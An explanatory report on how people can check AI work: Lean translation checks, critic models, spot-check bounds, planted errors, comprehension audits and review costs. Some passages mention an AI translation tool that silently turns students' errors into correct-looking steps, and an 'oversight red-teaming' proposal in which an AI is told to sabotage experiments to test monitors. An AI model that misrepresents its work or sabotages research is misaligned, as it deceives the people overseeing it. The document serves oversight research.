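Programs can catch some bad translations of problems into Lean. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses problems that have exactly one right answer. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the translation must be wrong. This test flagged 1.8% of problems translated by GPT-5.6 Sol and 5.4% of translations by three open models. The true error rates are probably higher, because the test misses bad translations that allow only one answer.

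The results for *LeanSide* (2026), a tool that translates students' proofs into Lean to check them, are more worrying. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. One common cause was that Lean would not accept the student's mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, so the tool silently corrected it. A teacher who relied on the translation would see a correct step where the student had made an error.

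One remedy is to have an AI translate the Lean statement back into English without seeing the original English, so that people who can't read Lean can compare the two versions. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) combines this with a numerical test and a search for trivially true statements, on the grounds that "No single check establishes faithfulness".

### Code that passes its tests

Most work has no formal statement to prove, but some software does. De Moura's talk *Lean* (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a data-compression library, into Lean. The new version passed the library's tests, and the AI then proved that compressing and decompressing any file under one gibibyte returns the original. Tests can only try some of those files. But a program that made no file smaller could satisfy the same theorem, so people still have to ask whether the theorem covers everything they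 need.

Most programs have tests but no proof, and Rein found in 2025 work cited by Relins and Birks that passing the tests does not make a program fit for use. Tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. A program can pass them all and still be too confusing for anyone else to maintain, or fail on an unusual customer record. Models have improved much since 2025, so the share of unfit programs may have fallen. But if a developer leaves a requirement out of the tests, someone still needs to check the code for it.

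### Restricting the task

The simplest way to restore a bounded domain is to use a narrow tool. Relins and Birks recommend this whenever an organisation has the data and expertise to build one. If the organisation uses a general-purpose model instead, they want it to document its reasons. They accept that a narrow tool will not be practical for many tasks.

The alternative is to put a general-purpose model inside a product that does one job. Relins and Birks object that the model keeps its properties in any product, including a tendency to invent facts and justify its answers persuasively. They would apply the same standard to a longer process in which a general-purpose model handles only one step, such as extracting details from a report, because its errors affect every later step.

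This objection is strong if the product still writes free text. A model that only summarises police reports can leave out the mention of a knife. It can also describe one person's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed" because of their ethnicity, and an officer would have to compare many summaries to notice.

The objection is much weaker if software limits the model to a fixed set of outputs. Suppose a police force uses a model to sort incoming reports into five categories, and the software discards anything else the model writes. Whatever causes a failure, the result can only be a wrong category or no category. The force can have officers label 1,000 past reports and measure how often the model agrees with them, overall and for each ethnic group. It can also measure how often its reviewers correct the model's wrong choices.

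Engineers validate a narrow tool in much the same way, except that they have to collect labelled examples to build it. A police force using a general-purpose model can skip this work and still have a model that appears to function. Even if the force does the work, the results may no longer hold once the developer updates the model or a new online form changes what the reports look like. The software around the model also has to restrict it to sorting reports, because the model may not follow a prompt telling it to do nothing else.

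When a system has a fixed set of outputs, people can measure its error rate, but that rate can still be high. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system had to answer yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous. In the half of the cases used for development, the systems were right 66% to 76% of the time, so a hospital would still need people to review the answers.

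### Can another model supply the expertise?

If the reviewer lacks expertise, a second model can criticise the first model's work. In 2024 OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out bugs in code so that people could judge ChatGPT's answers better. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites an earlier study, by Saunders and colleagues in 2022, in which critiques written by a model helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. The FindTheFlaws tests showed that newer models are strong critics.

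A good critic gives the reviewer something specific to check. The restaurant owner who asked a model about her lease had no reason to look at clause 22. If a critic mentions the clause, she can read it herself in a minute without having to trust the critic.

She gets no such help with errors the critic misses. A critic that catches 80% of errors misses 20%. Adding an equally good critic would reduce this to 4% if the two critics' misses were unrelated, but wouldn't help if they missed the same errors. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* gives an example of shared misses. When the researchers told two AI judges that Lean had accepted two different answers, both judges changed 17 verdicts to unfaithful. The judges could explain the faults once they had this evidence but had not found them on their own, so a different kind of check was more useful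 here than another model's opinion.

A critic may also know too little about the subject. In simulations for *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a weaker model questioned a stronger one about its answers. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct initial answers without a change, and 15% of its wrong ones. On a harder set of academic questions, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no longer a reason to trust an answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better when it questioned GPT-5.5 on the same harder set, accepting 73% of the correct answers, but it still accepted 37% of the wrong ones.

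Another option is to show the reviewer the evidence an AI has found but not its verdict. This approach had mixed results in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study.

### How many checks are enough?

A reviewer who can't redo the work can question the model and check parts of its answer, but she needs to know when she has checked enough. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* borrows a method from computer science in which a weak verifier tests a powerful prover's claims. The reviewer runs a series of checks and rejects the claim if any fails.

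The analysis needs two error bounds for each round. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the reviewer carries out correctly. The second is the highest chance that she makes a mistake in carrying out the check, 1 − c, where c is the lowest chance that she does it correctly. In the worst case, every check she gets wrong counts as a pass. A false claim then passes a round with a probability of at most 1 − c(1 − q), and for n rounds:

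chance of accepting a false claim ≤ [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ

This bound holds whatever the model answers. If the claim is true and the model always answers adequately, the reviewer accepts the claim with probability at least cⁿ. Extra rounds therefore catch more false claims but also give her more chances to reject a true one.

The method works well for checking the product of two large matrices, or tables of numbers. Suppose a model claims that A times B is C. The reviewer picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times the same column. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time, so q is 50%. If she carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, then after five rounds she will accept a wrong C at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 95% of the time. Five rounds can take much less work than multiplying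 the matrices.

Spot checks work badly for a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, a random check has a 1% chance of finding the violation, so q is 99%. A reviewer who does 90% of her checks correctly would need more than 300 passed checks to reduce the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5%. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and would catch the violation 99% of the time if her mistakes were independent.

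Random checks are therefore efficient when any error is likely to affect each check. The missing clause in the lease memo is more like the broken requirement in the schedule, and the owner also has no complete list of what the memo should cover. Asking the model more questions gives her no guarantee unless each question has a known chance of exposing the omission.

Nobody has tested the method on people. The value of c must also hold when a model words its answers in a way that makes reviewers more likely to make mistakes, so a reviewer's average accuracy in an ordinary trial would not be enough to establish it.

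### Planting errors

An organisation can find out how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in their ordinary work. The reviewer who gets 200 approval requests a day from an agent, one in 1,000 of them harmful, would take about two years to see 100 harmful requests, and her employer might never learn which ones she had wrongly approved. If her employer plants two a day, she will see 100 in ten weeks, enough for a useful estimate of her detection rate. Her employer also has to count the harmless requests she refuses, and make sure nothing happens if she approves a planted one.

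Planted errors include only the kinds that someone thought to list, so a reviewer's success at catching wrong doses is little evidence that she will notice omissions. Past errors that a model made and a reviewer missed are better to plant than invented ones, because they include faults that people find hard to see. Planting two errors a day would also make harmful requests 11 times as common, which may keep the reviewer alert, but she may catch fewer errors if the planting stops.

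AI companies could run a similar test on the research their models carry out. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues called "oversight red-teaming". A company would direct an AI system to sabotage experiments, for example, and check whether the company's oversight caught the attempt. Bodkin and colleagues read the proposal as mainly a test of automated monitors, but a company could also count the attempts its staff notice.

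### Do people understand the work they approve?

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing directly whether people understand the work they are responsible for. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and study the code and records. The people responsible would then meet the auditor at short notice for perhaps 90 minutes and explain how the work was designed, what it does and how it can fail. They could use AI to find and display material but not to answer the auditor's questions. At least one person would have to understand each important part. If nobody understood one of those parts, the company would pause any release that depended on the work.

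A company could discover a widespread problem by auditing a random sample of its work. If staff did not understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one piece of work they did not understand. If the share were 5%, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance.

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Someone other than the contributor still reviewed about 80% of the proposed changes that showed no sign of AI use. But by June 2026, reviewers were writing 54% fewer comments per thousand lines on these changes than in early 2024, and 64% fewer on changes with detectable AI use. A manager who tracked only the share of changes without detectable AI use that were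 reviewed would have missed the decline in comments.

Reviewers may have left fewer comments per line for reasons other than carelessness. AI may write cleaner or more repetitive code that needs fewer comments. With nearly three times as much code to read, reviewers may also have written as many comments in total as before. But some people admit to reading less. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

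No company has tried a comprehension audit yet. Passing one would also be weak evidence that staff catch errors, because a programmer can explain how a program works and still overlook a bug. But an audit tests whether anyone knows the work well enough to deal with an unexpected failure, which planted errors do not test.

### What a given reliability costs

Test results are more useful to a buyer if they include the amount of review a system needs. In Chatrath and colleagues' study of hospital records, people reviewed only the answers in which a system had stated low confidence, much as in confidence-based routing. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

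reliability = sa + (1 − s)h

Here s is the share of answers that are accepted without review, a is the system's accuracy on those answers, and h is the share of the other cases that reviewers get right.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. The researchers chose a confidence threshold for each system on 375 cases and tested it on another 375, with a reliability target of 76%. To meet the target, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to whether it was right. A hospital using GPT-5.4 would have to review 96 more answers per 1,000 cases than one using Sonnet 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence levels, and the only threshold that worked sent every case to a person.

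The study assumed that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right and did not measure their accuracy. This assumption also means that no arrangement in the study could be more than 90% reliable. The published figures imply that, with the same thresholds and safety margins, reviewers would have to be right on at least 68% of the cases they received from Sonnet 5 and at least 81% of those from GPT-5.4.

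These cases may be harder than average, because the system was unsure about them. On the uncertain cases in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, unaided crowd workers were right 71.3% of the time, which would be enough for Sonnet 5 but not for GPT-5.4. Clinicians reading hospital records may do much better, but a hospital should measure their accuracy before it relies on a figure of 90%.

### Sampling after release

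A hospital can get this measurement from its own work. Each month it could draw a random sample of cases and have an independent expert redo each one without seeing the AI's answer or the reviewer's. Comparing the three answers gives the AI's error rate, the reviewers' detection rate and their false override rate. Like the monitoring the FDA is considering, this samples tasks in their real proportions.

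If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, a sample of 300 will contain about 30 errors. If reviewers catch 21 of them, the estimated detection rate is 70%, give or take 16 percentage points. A year of such samples would narrow the margin to about five points. The expert may also notice kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

This takes a lot of expert time and finds errors only after they have reached patients. It is also likely to miss rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases has only about a 30% chance of appearing in a year's sample of 3,600. If one such failure could kill a patient or destroy a company's records, restricting what the system can do offers better protection than checking a sample of its work afterwards.
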